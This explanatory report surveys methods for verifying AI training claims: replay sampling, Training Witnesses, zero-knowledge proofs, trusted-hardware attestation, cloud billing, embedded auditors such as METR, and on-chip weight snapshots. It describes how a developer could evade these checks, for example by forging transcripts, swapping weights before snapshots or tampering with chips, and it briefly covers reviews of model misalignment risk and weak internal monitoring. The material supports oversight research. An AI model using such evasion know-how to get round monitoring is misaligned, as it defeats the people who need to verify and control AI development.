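With *p* at 1%, the chance of catching the developer is:

| False steps | Chance of detection |
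|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |

For 300 false steps, the calculation is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95.

For a given number of false steps and a given replay rate, the chance of catching at least one does not depend on the length of the run. Replaying 1% of steps is as likely to catch one of 300 false steps in a run of a million steps as in a run of 18,000, but the longer run takes much more computing to check. A verifier that only cares about large violations can avoid most of that computing. If 1% of a million steps are false, replaying each step with probability 0.03% catches at least one of the 10,000 false steps 95% of the time, and the verifier replays only about 300 steps in all.

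Random replay is therefore well suited to rules that a developer can only break on a large scale, such as a limit on the size of a run, but poorly suited to a rule against certain data, which it could break in a single step.

### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs on the developer's own machines during training. It repeats randomly chosen training steps and writes a signed record, which anyone can check later with little computation. The system is meant to make machine-learning papers more trustworthy, and it includes a public leaderboard to which researchers can submit their records.

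The scheme has three parties. The trainer runs the training and may be dishonest. The recording program, which Liu and Sharma call the prover, runs on the trainer's machines. The verifier has to trust one small part of it, an attesting program that holds the signing keys, but the rest deserves no more trust than the trainer. The verifier checks the finished record, which requires the complete starting state of the run.

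The record opens with hashes of the starting state, the training function and the recording software. It then has an entry for each training step, which the program builds up in this order:

1. Before the step, it records a sketch of the weights (a kind of fingerprint), a hash of the optimizer state and hashes of the data.
2. After the step, it records the sketch of the new weights and the hash of the new optimizer state.
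3. It calculates a number between 0 and 1 from what it has recorded so far and a secret. If the number is at or below the chosen rate, such as 0.01, it replays the step. The trainer has already committed to its result by then, so it can't cheat only on the steps that will escape.
4. In a replay, it runs the declared training function again on the same inputs. It compares the new sketch and the complete optimizer state with the originals, along with one weight chosen at random.
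5. It adds a hash of the previous entry and signs the new one with a key that it uses only once.

Altering an old entry would change its hash and break the link to the next entry. The trainer also can't keep repeating a whole run until the random checks miss the false steps. The attesting program generates a one-time number for each run, and the verifier allows only one attempt per number and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

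The sketch makes the system fast. Proof-of-learning saves full checkpoints, which would be far too slow at every step. The sketch is a few weighted sums of the numbers in each row of a weight matrix, using fixed random multipliers, and the program hashes those sums. With *l* sums per row, any change to *l* or fewer weights in the row will alter the sketch, at least in exact arithmetic. To hide a change, the trainer would have to spread it over more than *l* weights, which makes a random check of a single weight more likely to land on an altered one.

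The data hashes cover short overlapping passages, so a verifier can check whether a particular passage was in the training data. A developer could show that it used a declared dataset, or that it did not train on the questions in a public test. The second check works even if the developer publishes only the weights. However, a hash matches only exact wording, so the check would miss a paraphrased test question.

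Liu and Sharma prove that the chance of accepting a record falls exponentially with the number of false steps, at a rate that depends on the kind of cheating. Training on undeclared data would normally change the optimizer state, which the program compares in full, so a replay would catch it. With a 1% replay rate, the chance of escaping detection is at most 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>, as in the calculation above. But the proof also has to cover a trainer who changes only the weights and leaves the sketch and the optimizer state intact. A replay is certain to catch that change only if the one randomly chosen weight is among those altered. For a model with billions of weights, this worst-case guarantee can be close to worthless.

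The experimental results were better than the worst case. The researchers tried to train a 100-million-parameter model to behave differently while keeping its sketch the same, but they could detect every attempt from the sketch. With 1% of steps replayed, the full system also caught nearly all cases where the trainer added, removed or swapped data in amounts that had been enough to poison a model in earlier studies.

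Tests of the system's overhead covered models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With the largest model split across two Nvidia H100 chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The same overhead would lengthen a year-long run by up to 69 days. Nobody has yet shown how the system performs on thousands of chips, the scale at which a frontier developer would need it.

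The guarantee also depends on Liu and Sharma's assumption that the trainer cannot imitate the attesting program, extract its code, or modify it without spoiling the record. The program runs on a machine that the trainer controls, and only obfuscation (scrambling the code to make it very hard to understand) protects its keys. Liu and Sharma did not commission a professional security audit, but they gave a copy of the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, which failed to produce a false record that passed as valid in eight hours.

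This may be good enough for a research leaderboard, since few academics would go to such lengths to fake a training run. But a state could have a team of specialists attack the program for months, and they would need to succeed only once. Keeping the keys in secure hardware, or proving the attesting program's work cryptographically, would avoid relying on obfuscation. The formal proof assumes a cryptographic method of this kind.

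The system also does not verify where the starting weights came from, so that it can allow for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. A developer could therefore supply a perfect record that begins with a model it had already trained on forbidden data. Jia and colleagues require every earlier model to have its own proof, which would close this gap, but only if developers had kept such records from the beginning.

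### What exact repetition would change

If training were bit-exact, so that the same inputs always gave exactly the same weights, the verifier could set δ, the tolerance for rounding differences, to zero. The verifier could then compare two short hashes instead of two huge files, and a forger could not hide changes within the tolerance. Even a tiny amount of added data would show up if the verifier replayed the right segment.

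A way to check training records would also help users of fully open models, whose developers publish the weights, data and code. Zingg and colleagues point out that users can't currently confirm that the published data and code produced the published weights, because a second run would produce different weights. Researchers have demonstrated efficient methods for reproducing training on models of about 1 billion parameters, but not on frontier models.

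Developers can repeat a training run exactly by forcing chips to add numbers in a fixed order, but this slows training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the slowdown at 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 chips. The slowdown is much larger when several chips share the work on each matrix, as they often do in large runs, because the existing settings that guarantee a fixed order then reduce the communication bandwidth between those chips by 64–89%.

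Exact matching would also make hardware faults look like cheating. Chips occasionally make errors that nobody notices, and these are more likely to occur in a run that uses thousands of chips for several months. A single error would leave an honest developer with a training step that does not match when replayed. The same researchers list distinguishing these errors from deliberate changes as an open problem.

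### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. For training, the statement would be that specific hidden weights resulted from running a declared procedure on specific hidden data. The developer commits to the weights and data, translates each calculation into equations, and produces a short proof that all the equations hold. The verifier doesn't need the data or comparable hardware, and doesn't have to trust a chipmaker. If the proof covers every step, a single false step makes it fail, except with negligible probability.

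The obstacle is the computing time required of the developer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares recent systems, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure for an older one, Kaizen. The systems ran on different hardware and with different settings, so the times below are only roughly comparable.

| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time |
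|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step, small adapter only | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) | One fine-tuning step, small adapter only | Size not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score on chosen texts | 1.1–1.5 billion; 13 billion | 41–59 seconds; 131 seconds |

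An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer trains while leaving the original model fixed, so its training steps are much simpler than those in a full training run. Proving a step with VeriLoRA still takes about 1,000 times as long as performing it. At 249 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps on one chip would take 29 days. If the thousandfold overhead applied to the 4,000-chip run, the proof would occupy 4 million chips for a year. Baker and colleagues estimate an even higher overhead for full training, about 500,000 times.

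Xia and colleagues explain why the proofs take so much computation. AI chips are fast because they do rough arithmetic on short numbers, typically 8 or 16 bits long. The proofs use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, which in some systems are 256 bits long, so the fastest parts of the chip are largely idle. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one adapter step on a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, and has to process the model one layer at a time to fit in the memory available.

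The system by Liang and colleagues requires less computation because it proves how well a finished model performs, not how it was trained. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then picks some texts, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them. The computation required therefore doesn't depend on how long training took, but two models with completely different training histories could pass the same audit. This would help a customer who wants assurance about a secret model's performance, but not a verifier who needs to know what data or how much compute went into it. The reported times cover only the main operations in the model, not a complete proof.

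Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a different design could reduce the developer's burden to 2–10% of the cost of training. Before training, the developer would commit to the model's design, the starting weights and the data. During training, it would publish hashes of intermediate results, while a device installed by the auditor hashed the traffic between machines. The auditor would then choose random steps and random values within them, and the developer would repeat those steps and supply zero-knowledge proofs that the chosen values were correct. If 1% of all values were wrong, a check of 4,605 random values would miss the error with probability 0.99<sup>4,605</sup>, or about 10<sup>−20</sup>.

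Most of the saving comes from proving a sample of steps instead of all of them, so, as with random replay, a single false step will probably go undetected unless the auditor picks it. The design also depends on exact repetition, which accounts for most of the estimated overhead. Nobody has built the full system. Its designers estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof, at a useful scale, of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight.

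The first version would also exclude reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which together cover much of current practice. Solar Open 2, for example, uses both. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design for checking computing between parties that distrust each other, therefore makes replay on disconnected computers its tentative first choice, with zero-knowledge proofs as the fallback if they mature.

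### Runs outside the record

Even a perfect proof covers only the run the developer submits. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues could include a running total of FLOP, so a developer who exceeded a committed limit during that run would fail the check. The total would not include a second run on other chips.

A training transcript would also leave out the compute that went into synthetic training data. It can identify every word of that data without revealing how the model that wrote it was trained. The developer might have trained that model itself in an undeclared run and still have a completely truthful transcript for the model it released.

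## Who besides the developer can vouch for the record?

A training transcript comes from the developer's own computers, and signing it shows only that the developer stands by it. A witness to the run, whether a person, a company or a device, could make the record harder to fake. If the witness collects a hash of each checkpoint on the day it is saved, the developer has to commit to its account before knowing what anyone will later ask. If the witness also keeps the hashes where the developer can't reach them, any later change to the record will be detectable. A hundred hashes of 32 bytes each take up only 3,200 bytes.

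A public signing log such as Sigstore's already establishes when an entry was made and exposes later changes. But its operators learn only that somebody signed a file, and they would log the hash of an invented checkpoint as readily as a real one's. A better witness would observe part of the run itself and have no reason to confirm a false account. The chip, the cloud provider and a human auditor could each provide evidence about a different part of the run, but relying on any of them means accepting a new root of trust.

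### The chip

Many processors can report which software they are running and sign the report with a key that the machine's owner can't read. The root of trust is the manufacturer, which designs the circuits and issues the keys. The process usually works like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip, together with a short program that nobody can change later. It issues a certificate for the matching public key.
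2. When the machine starts, the fixed program checks the signature on the next program, the firmware, and runs it only if the signature is valid. The firmware checks the program after it in the same way, and so on up to the operating system. This is secure boot.
3. The machine also hashes each program before running it and adds the hash to a special register, which software can add to but not overwrite.
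4. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the contents of the register, and the verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. This is remote attestation. The random number stops the owner from sending an old report again.
5. The training program runs in a protected environment, an area of encrypted memory that the machine's operator can't read or alter. When training ends, the program adds hashes of the data and the finished weights to a final signed report.

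The register in step 3 never stores a plain list. Each new hash is combined with the old contents:

*R*<sub>new</sub> = *H*( *R*<sub>old</sub>, *H*(program) )

The final value therefore depends on every program that has run since the machine started, and on their order. If the owner starts a modified program and later switches to the approved one, the register still holds a value that the approved software alone would never produce. The verifier calculates the expected value from its own copies of the approved programs and compares it with the value in the register.

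*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, AICert, built by the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security. AICert relies on the Trusted Platform Module, a security component found in most servers, which records hashes of the firmware and system files as the machine starts. The module then ties the training code and data to the resulting weights in a signed certificate. Anyone who has the data can hash it and check that it matches the certificate. This check doesn't require repeating any training, so it avoids the rounding differences that complicate replay.

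Aguirre and Millet overstate what the certificate can prove. They write that a verifier could use it to confirm that the developer used no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors. But a hash does not reveal what is in a dataset, so someone would still have to obtain the data and search it, and they acknowledge that AICert does not yet detect poisoned data or models. They also say that the method avoids relying on a trusted third party, but AICert used a virtual module, which is software that Microsoft runs on its Azure cloud, so users had to trust Microsoft. The system worked only for fine-tuning on publicly available data, and no outsider had audited it.

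Two years later, Zingg and colleagues report that this method, which they call attested training, has still been demonstrated only for small models and fine-tuning, mainly because of the limits of protected hardware.

Frontier training is difficult to run inside a protected environment because it needs so many chips. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, for the weight itself, the latest adjustment to it and the optimizer's running averages. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, that comes to about 6.5 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the model would need at least 81 chips before counting intermediate results. These chips exchange data at every training step, so the protected environment has to cover all of them and the connections between them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting held by the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center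 for AI Safety, describes current protected environments as typically unsuitable for large-scale training. They struggle even to run models whose weights take up several terabytes.

Long runs would also be harder to verify because, over several months, chips fail and engineers change the code, and each restart produces a new report with new hashes. A verifier could connect the reports by requiring the starting weights in each one to match the final weights in the one before, back to the random initial weights. Proof-of-learning similarly requires a proof for every earlier model.

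Even with better hardware, attested training only shifts trust from the developer to whoever vouches for the protected environment, as Zingg and colleagues point out. Customers may accept that, because a chipmaker that faked a report for one developer would risk its reputation with all its buyers. Rival states would find it much harder to accept. China could hardly assume that an American chipmaker would defy its own government, and the United States would have the same doubt about Huawei.

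All these protections are weaker against someone who has physical possession of the machine. A developer that rents chips is poorly placed to tamper with them because the cloud provider has possession, but a developer with its own data centre has possession itself. Under a treaty, the machines are usually on the territory of the state whose compliance is in question, and that state can give its own experts as much time with them as they need. The protections are therefore weakest where cheating would matter most. The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary concludes that reports from trusted hardware are likely to be insufficient on their own when a hostile state controls the data centre. It suggests adding tamper-detecting enclosures and instruments that measure the chips' activity from outside.

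A certificate for a training run also has to be connected to the model people use. With an open-weight model, anyone can hash the downloaded files and compare the result with the certificate. Customers of a closed model never receive the weights, so a developer could obtain a certificate for one model and serve them another. Proving which model is running appears feasible with current methods, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, and Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype.

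### Trusted hardware on the chip or around it

Harack and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, want to make protected computing acceptable to governments that distrust each other's hardware. They call their goal verifiable confidential computing, in which a computation stays secret but outsiders can confirm that it followed agreed rules. One approach relies on security features in the AI chips, while the other treats those chips as untrusted and puts the trusted hardware elsewhere.

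The second approach needs narrow-purpose verification hardware in each data centre, and a shared data centre that both sides have verified and that can analyse secret material without revealing it. Neither exists at scale yet. The hardware might, for example, record hashes of the data that passes between chips. The shared data centre would then serve as the trusted cluster from Shavit's design, using the hashes as an independent record of what the chips did.

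A device with a single job is much easier to inspect than an AI chip. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and no foreign inspector could confirm what they all do. Two governments might be able to agree on a simple recorder, build it together and take random samples apart. Both sides would then be trusting equipment they had examined, and neither would have to rely on the other's chipmaker.

The approach is expensive, partly because Harack and colleagues plan for difficult conditions. They assume developers could spread a large training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites would need the devices too. They also assume a future treaty might cover military and intelligence uses of AI, where any leak would be unacceptable. A company that wants customers to believe its model card probably wouldn't pay for all this, but it might use the chip features it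 already has.

### The cloud provider

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider keeps its own records of how many the developer had, of which type and for how long, because it needs them for billing. It creates these records during the run, and to falsify them it would probably have to falsify its accounts as well. Anyone relying on the records still has to trust the provider's management and its metering systems.

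Billing records are a good way to check claims about chip time. Upstage reports that Solar Open 2 took 2 million hours on B200 chips, the equivalent of running 1,000 chips for 83 days. If a company had rented that capacity, its provider could confirm the figure in an afternoon.

The records also put a ceiling on the compute. At the B200's maximum 16-bit speed of 2,250 trillion operations per second, the calculation is

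2,000,000 hours × 3,600 × (2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

That is about 15 times the estimate for Solar Open 2's main run, and above the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. At a more realistic 40% of the maximum speed, the same chip time allows 6.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below the threshold, but 8-bit arithmetic could raise it above the threshold again. A verifier can therefore use a bill to rule out very large runs, but near a legal limit they also need to know how efficiently the chips ran and in which number format.

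Providers often also hold more detailed records, such as power use and network traffic, which help distinguish a busy chip from an idle one. They generally can't tell what data a customer trained on, because customers insist on privacy. Protected environments, which exist largely to hide a chip's computations from the provider, further limit what the provider can confirm. One provider's records also don't cover chips that the developer rented from another.

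The provider may also have a stake in the developer. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer they evaluate. By that standard, these providers would not qualify to vouch for the developers they have funded, although their billing records would still be useful evidence.

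When the developer and the provider are the same company, there is no second party to vouch for the record. Google and Meta, for example, train models in their own data centres, so their usage records are internal documents, and publishing them would be a more detailed form of self-attestation. The remaining outside evidence would come from suppliers. A chipmaker knows how many chips it sold to the company, and an electricity supplier knows how much power a site consumed, but neither can link those totals to a particular model.

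If a separate company provides the compute, the developer's own government can demand records from both companies, compare them, and penalize whichever one lied. To deceive the government, employees of both companies would have to agree on a false account and stick to it. A rival state gains much less from comparing the records, because the developer's government may be able to order both companies to give the same false figures.

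### The auditor

A human auditor can ask about things that can't be learned from a chip or a bill, such as why a company abandoned a run or where a dataset came from. Trust then depends on the auditor's competence and honesty, and on the company's willingness to show the auditor everything relevant.

In the United States, outside audits of frontier developers are becoming normal, though they remain voluntary. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, agreeing to work with "independent auditors" on whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 3 December, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to engage an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, according to a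 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is a deadline for hiring the auditor but none for finishing the audit. The companies will also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the dated commitments requires anyone to check whether a company has described its training data or compute truthfully. An auditor might check this anyway, if the company allows it.

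The work of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, shows what such auditors can currently see. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. The three researchers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to rule out misalignment with confidence.

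Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained examples that the company left out of the public one. These examples led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could not have discovered this, so even modest access made a difference. However, the reviewers worked only from the internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could check Anthropic's reasoning against the evidence it presented, but not against the underlying records. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change during the publication process.

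On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team would have much closer access than before, similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it can't publish some safety-relevant information, including commercially sensitive details of compute and training, so it wants outsiders to examine that information and publish their conclusions. Such access is close to what a verifier of training records would need. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that embedded evaluators help assess training pipelines as well as finished models.

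More access has not led to more public evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions had removed less from earlier reviews. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found all five of Anthropic's redactions acceptable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

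Redaction rules like these let readers know that something is missing, which a model card does not, but readers still have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence showed. METR has at least disagreed with the company publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

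Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison with the government supervisors who work inside banks, because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its October and November reviews, which weaken the suggestion that METR would merely endorse the company's views. The reviews do not answer the objection about authority, because Anthropic could still revoke METR's authority after an unwelcome report, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

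It also matters when an auditor arrives. Until recently, external testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since some of the most serious risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, hopes to do embedded work itself and so has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument applies at least as strongly to training records. An auditor who arrives at the end receives a history the developer has already assembled, while one who is present throughout could collect the hash of each checkpoint, choose segments for replay without warning, and read sensitive data without taking it away.

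*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification that can withstand deliberate deception. The highest level is intended to be strong enough for treaties. For a short audit of a cooperative company, documents, interviews and temporary access to a model may be enough. An auditor who must account for possible deception needs lasting access and evidence that the company could not have altered.

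METR's arrangement with Anthropic provides more access than independence. Six METR employees have desks in the company's offices and can use internal tools, but they work on equipment that Anthropic supplies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A company determined to mislead them could control what appears on those machines. Auditors would be harder to deceive if they received signed reports directly from the chips and usage records directly from cloud providers, because they could compare both with what the company had shown them.

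## How would weight snapshots on chips expose a forbidden run?

A training transcript covers only the runs that a developer chooses to document. To expose the others, Shavit's 2023 design has each AI chip occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, whether or not its owner has declared a run. The owner must later account for every fingerprint that inspectors find.

### From the chip to the inspector

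A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the weights into pieces, called shards, and put one on each chip. The training program updates every shard after each step, so a chip that takes part in a run always holds a recent piece of the result. The design uses this as follows:

1. At every tick of the chip's clock, the firmware has a tiny chance of interrupting the chip's work. The interruptions might average one every ten days.
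2. The firmware copies the shard to the prover's own storage and computes a hash of it. This is a weight snapshot.
3. The firmware saves the hash in a part of the chip's memory that nothing else can write to. Alternatively, it signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and the chip stays frozen until the server acknowledges receipt.
4. The prover reports the hashes to the verifier, together with a hashed training transcript for each run that produced them.
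5. Inspectors choose chips at random from a list of all those the prover owns. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.
6. For each hash they find, the prover loads the stored shard and the full transcript onto a trusted cluster, which replays part of the run to see whether it leads to that shard.

The stored shard must match the hash exactly, which shows that the chip held it. The replayed weights only have to come close to the shard, because of rounding differences.

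The timing of snapshots has to be random because a prover who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each one and restore the real weights afterwards. If a central server ordered the snapshots, the order would travel through the prover's network, and the prover could delay it while swapping the weights. The chip therefore has to choose the time itself and give no warning.

A single snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, because no other run would produce the same shard by chance. The prover can either supply the true transcript, which reveals the violation, or supply none, which is a sign of guilt. The prover could also try to disable the logging, and Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can do this. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector would notice, so a sampled chip should contain either a snapshot or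 evidence of tampering.

The prover's remaining option is to forge a transcript, and there is no proven way to detect every forgery. The verifier also sees only one shard, so a forger could invent different weights for the rest of the model. Shavit's unproven intuition is that this would be about as hard as forging a transcript for the whole model, because the layers around the shard influence how its weights change during training.

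### How many chips do inspectors need to sample?

The number follows from a short calculation with these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Chips that inspectors sample in each monitoring period | To be calculated |
| *p* | Desired probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
| *H* | Size of the run, in FLOP | 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| *a* | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> (H100) |
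| *T* | Length of the run, in days | 30 |
| *T<sub>m</sub>* | Length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |
| *C* | Chips that the prover owns | 100,000 |
| *f* | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

A prover who wants to involve as few chips as possible would run them at full speed throughout. Each chip would then perform *aT* FLOP during the run, so the prover needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips. If the prover uses only that many, a chip picked at random from its stock of *C* chips took part in the run with probability *H*/(*aTC*).

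The chip must also have logged a snapshot. Snapshots occur independently at an average rate of *f* per day, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of at least one in a monitoring period is 1 − *e*<sup>−*f T<sub>m</sub>*</sup>. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that a sampled chip exposes the run:

*q* = (*H*/(*aTC*)) × (1 − *e*<sup>−*f T<sub>m</sub>*</sup>)

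All *s* chips sampled in one period fail to expose the run with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*s*</sup>. The run spans *T*/*T<sub>m</sub>* periods, so it escapes altogether with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*sT*/*T<sub>m</sub>*</sup>. The verifier wants this to be at most 1 − *p*. Taking logarithms and solving for *s* gives Shavit's formula:

*s* ≥ [ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − (*H*/(*aTC*))(1 − *e*<sup>−*f T<sub>m</sub>*</sup>)) ] × *T<sub>m</sub>*/*T*

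The run in the example is just below the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. To finish it in 30 days, a prover needs 3,819 H100 chips, or 3.8% of its stock of 100,000. The calculation is then:

- Chance that a chip in the run has logged a snapshot: 1 − *e*<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 0.950
- Chance that a sampled chip exposes the run: 0.0382 × 0.950 ≈ 0.0363
- Chips to sample: log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.0363) ≈ 62 a month, or 758 a year

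Inspectors would examine less than 1% of the chips each year. Doubling the sample to about 125 chips a month would raise the chance of detection from 90% to 99%.

Shavit's table gives 771 chips a year for this case. The difference from the exact formula is consistent with the common approximation of log(1 − *q*) as −*q*. This approximation overestimates the inspections needed, and the error grows with the size of the run. For a run of 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP among the same 100,000 chips, the table gives 60 chips a year and the exact formula gives about 45.

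If the rule limits the size of a training run, snapshots from before the run reaches the limit don't prove a violation, because the prover could still have stopped in time. The formula then guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, whose second half produces incriminating snapshots. A verifier who wants to catch smaller violations can set *H* to half the limit, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

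A prover gains little by using fewer chips for longer. The run in the example would need only 382 chips if it lasted 300 days, but inspectors would sample the stock ten times instead of once. If they still sampled 62 chips a month, the chance of detection would stay just under 90%. Using more chips for a shorter time is worse for the prover. If it finished the run in ten days, each chip would be less likely to have logged a snapshot, but the run would use three times as many chips as in the example, and the chance of detection would rise to 99%.

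Snapshots also slow down training, because a chip stops working while the firmware copies its memory, and the other chips in the run may have to wait for it. The 3,819 chips in the example would log about 382 snapshots a day. If each snapshot paused the whole run for one second, the run would lose 0.4% of its time. A run on 100,000 chips would pause 10,000 times a day and lose about 12%, which few developers would accept. The verifier could take snapshots less often and inspect more chips instead. In the example, taking one snapshot per chip every 100 days would mean sampling 231 chips a month instead of 62, so a tenfold cut in interruptions would require less than four times as many inspections.

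### How many inspectors would the world need?

To catch a government that spreads a forbidden run over several firms' chips, Shavit would sample from all the world's chips as a single pool. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need about 232,000 samples a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within 30 days of its end. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

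The answer depends almost entirely on the run's size relative to the world's total computing capacity. Newer chips are faster, so a forbidden run needs fewer of them, but the same total capacity also consists of fewer chips. The estimate can therefore be updated by measuring the capacity of all chips in H100-equivalents. Shavit's assumed stock comes to 30 million H100-equivalents.

In January 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI put the actual stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). In July, it gave a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips (*How to Catch a GPU*). The table treats both figures as H100-equivalents and keeps Shavit's other assumptions.

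| Run to be caught | Samples a year, 15 million | Inspectors, 15 million | Inspectors, 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (GPT-3) | 3.65 million | About 3,650 | About 4,900 |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 116,000 | 116 | 156 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 11,400 | 12 | 16 |
| 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 3,300 | 4 | 5 |

The last row is a rough estimate of a frontier run, since developers rarely publish the size of their largest runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier developers as typically using more than 100,000 H100s. Running 100,000 of them for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed gives 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

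These numbers could be higher now. The stock of chips has probably grown since January, and the number of inspectors needed grows in proportion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that major AI labs now widely train with 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in that format as in the 16-bit format Shavit assumed, so a run needs about half as many chips and inspectors have to sample about twice as many. Fewer than a dozen inspectors could still cover the frontier-sized run. A run of GPT-3's size would need thousands, so the method is practical only for large runs.

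Reading the chips may be easier than checking the hashes stored on them. At one snapshot every ten days, each sampled chip would hold about three hashes from the previous month. The 116,000 samples in the second row would produce roughly 350,000 hashes a year, each of which needs a matching transcript. Shavit's figure of 232 inspectors doesn't include the people and computers needed to check those transcripts.

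### Problems that remain open

The firmware must first find the weights. Different training programs put them in different parts of a chip's memory, alongside data and intermediate results. Shavit suggests that the chip could also log the compiled program it was running, so the verifier could later work out where that program stored the weights. A stricter option is to let the chip run only programs that a trusted server has checked and signed, much as Apple does with apps for its phones. Neither option fully protects against a prover who disguises the weights as something else. Baker and colleagues list finding disguised models and data among the main unsolved problems of on-chip verification.

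AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and there is no simple way to tell from a snapshot whether a chip was training a model. Some of this work could move to ordinary processors, and Baker and colleagues suggest replaying parts of the rest, as with training. Shavit concludes that, until better methods exist, some chips will have to be exempt from logging. Schools and small research groups might need exemptions too, because compliance would cost them too much. The guarantee would then apply only to the remaining chips.

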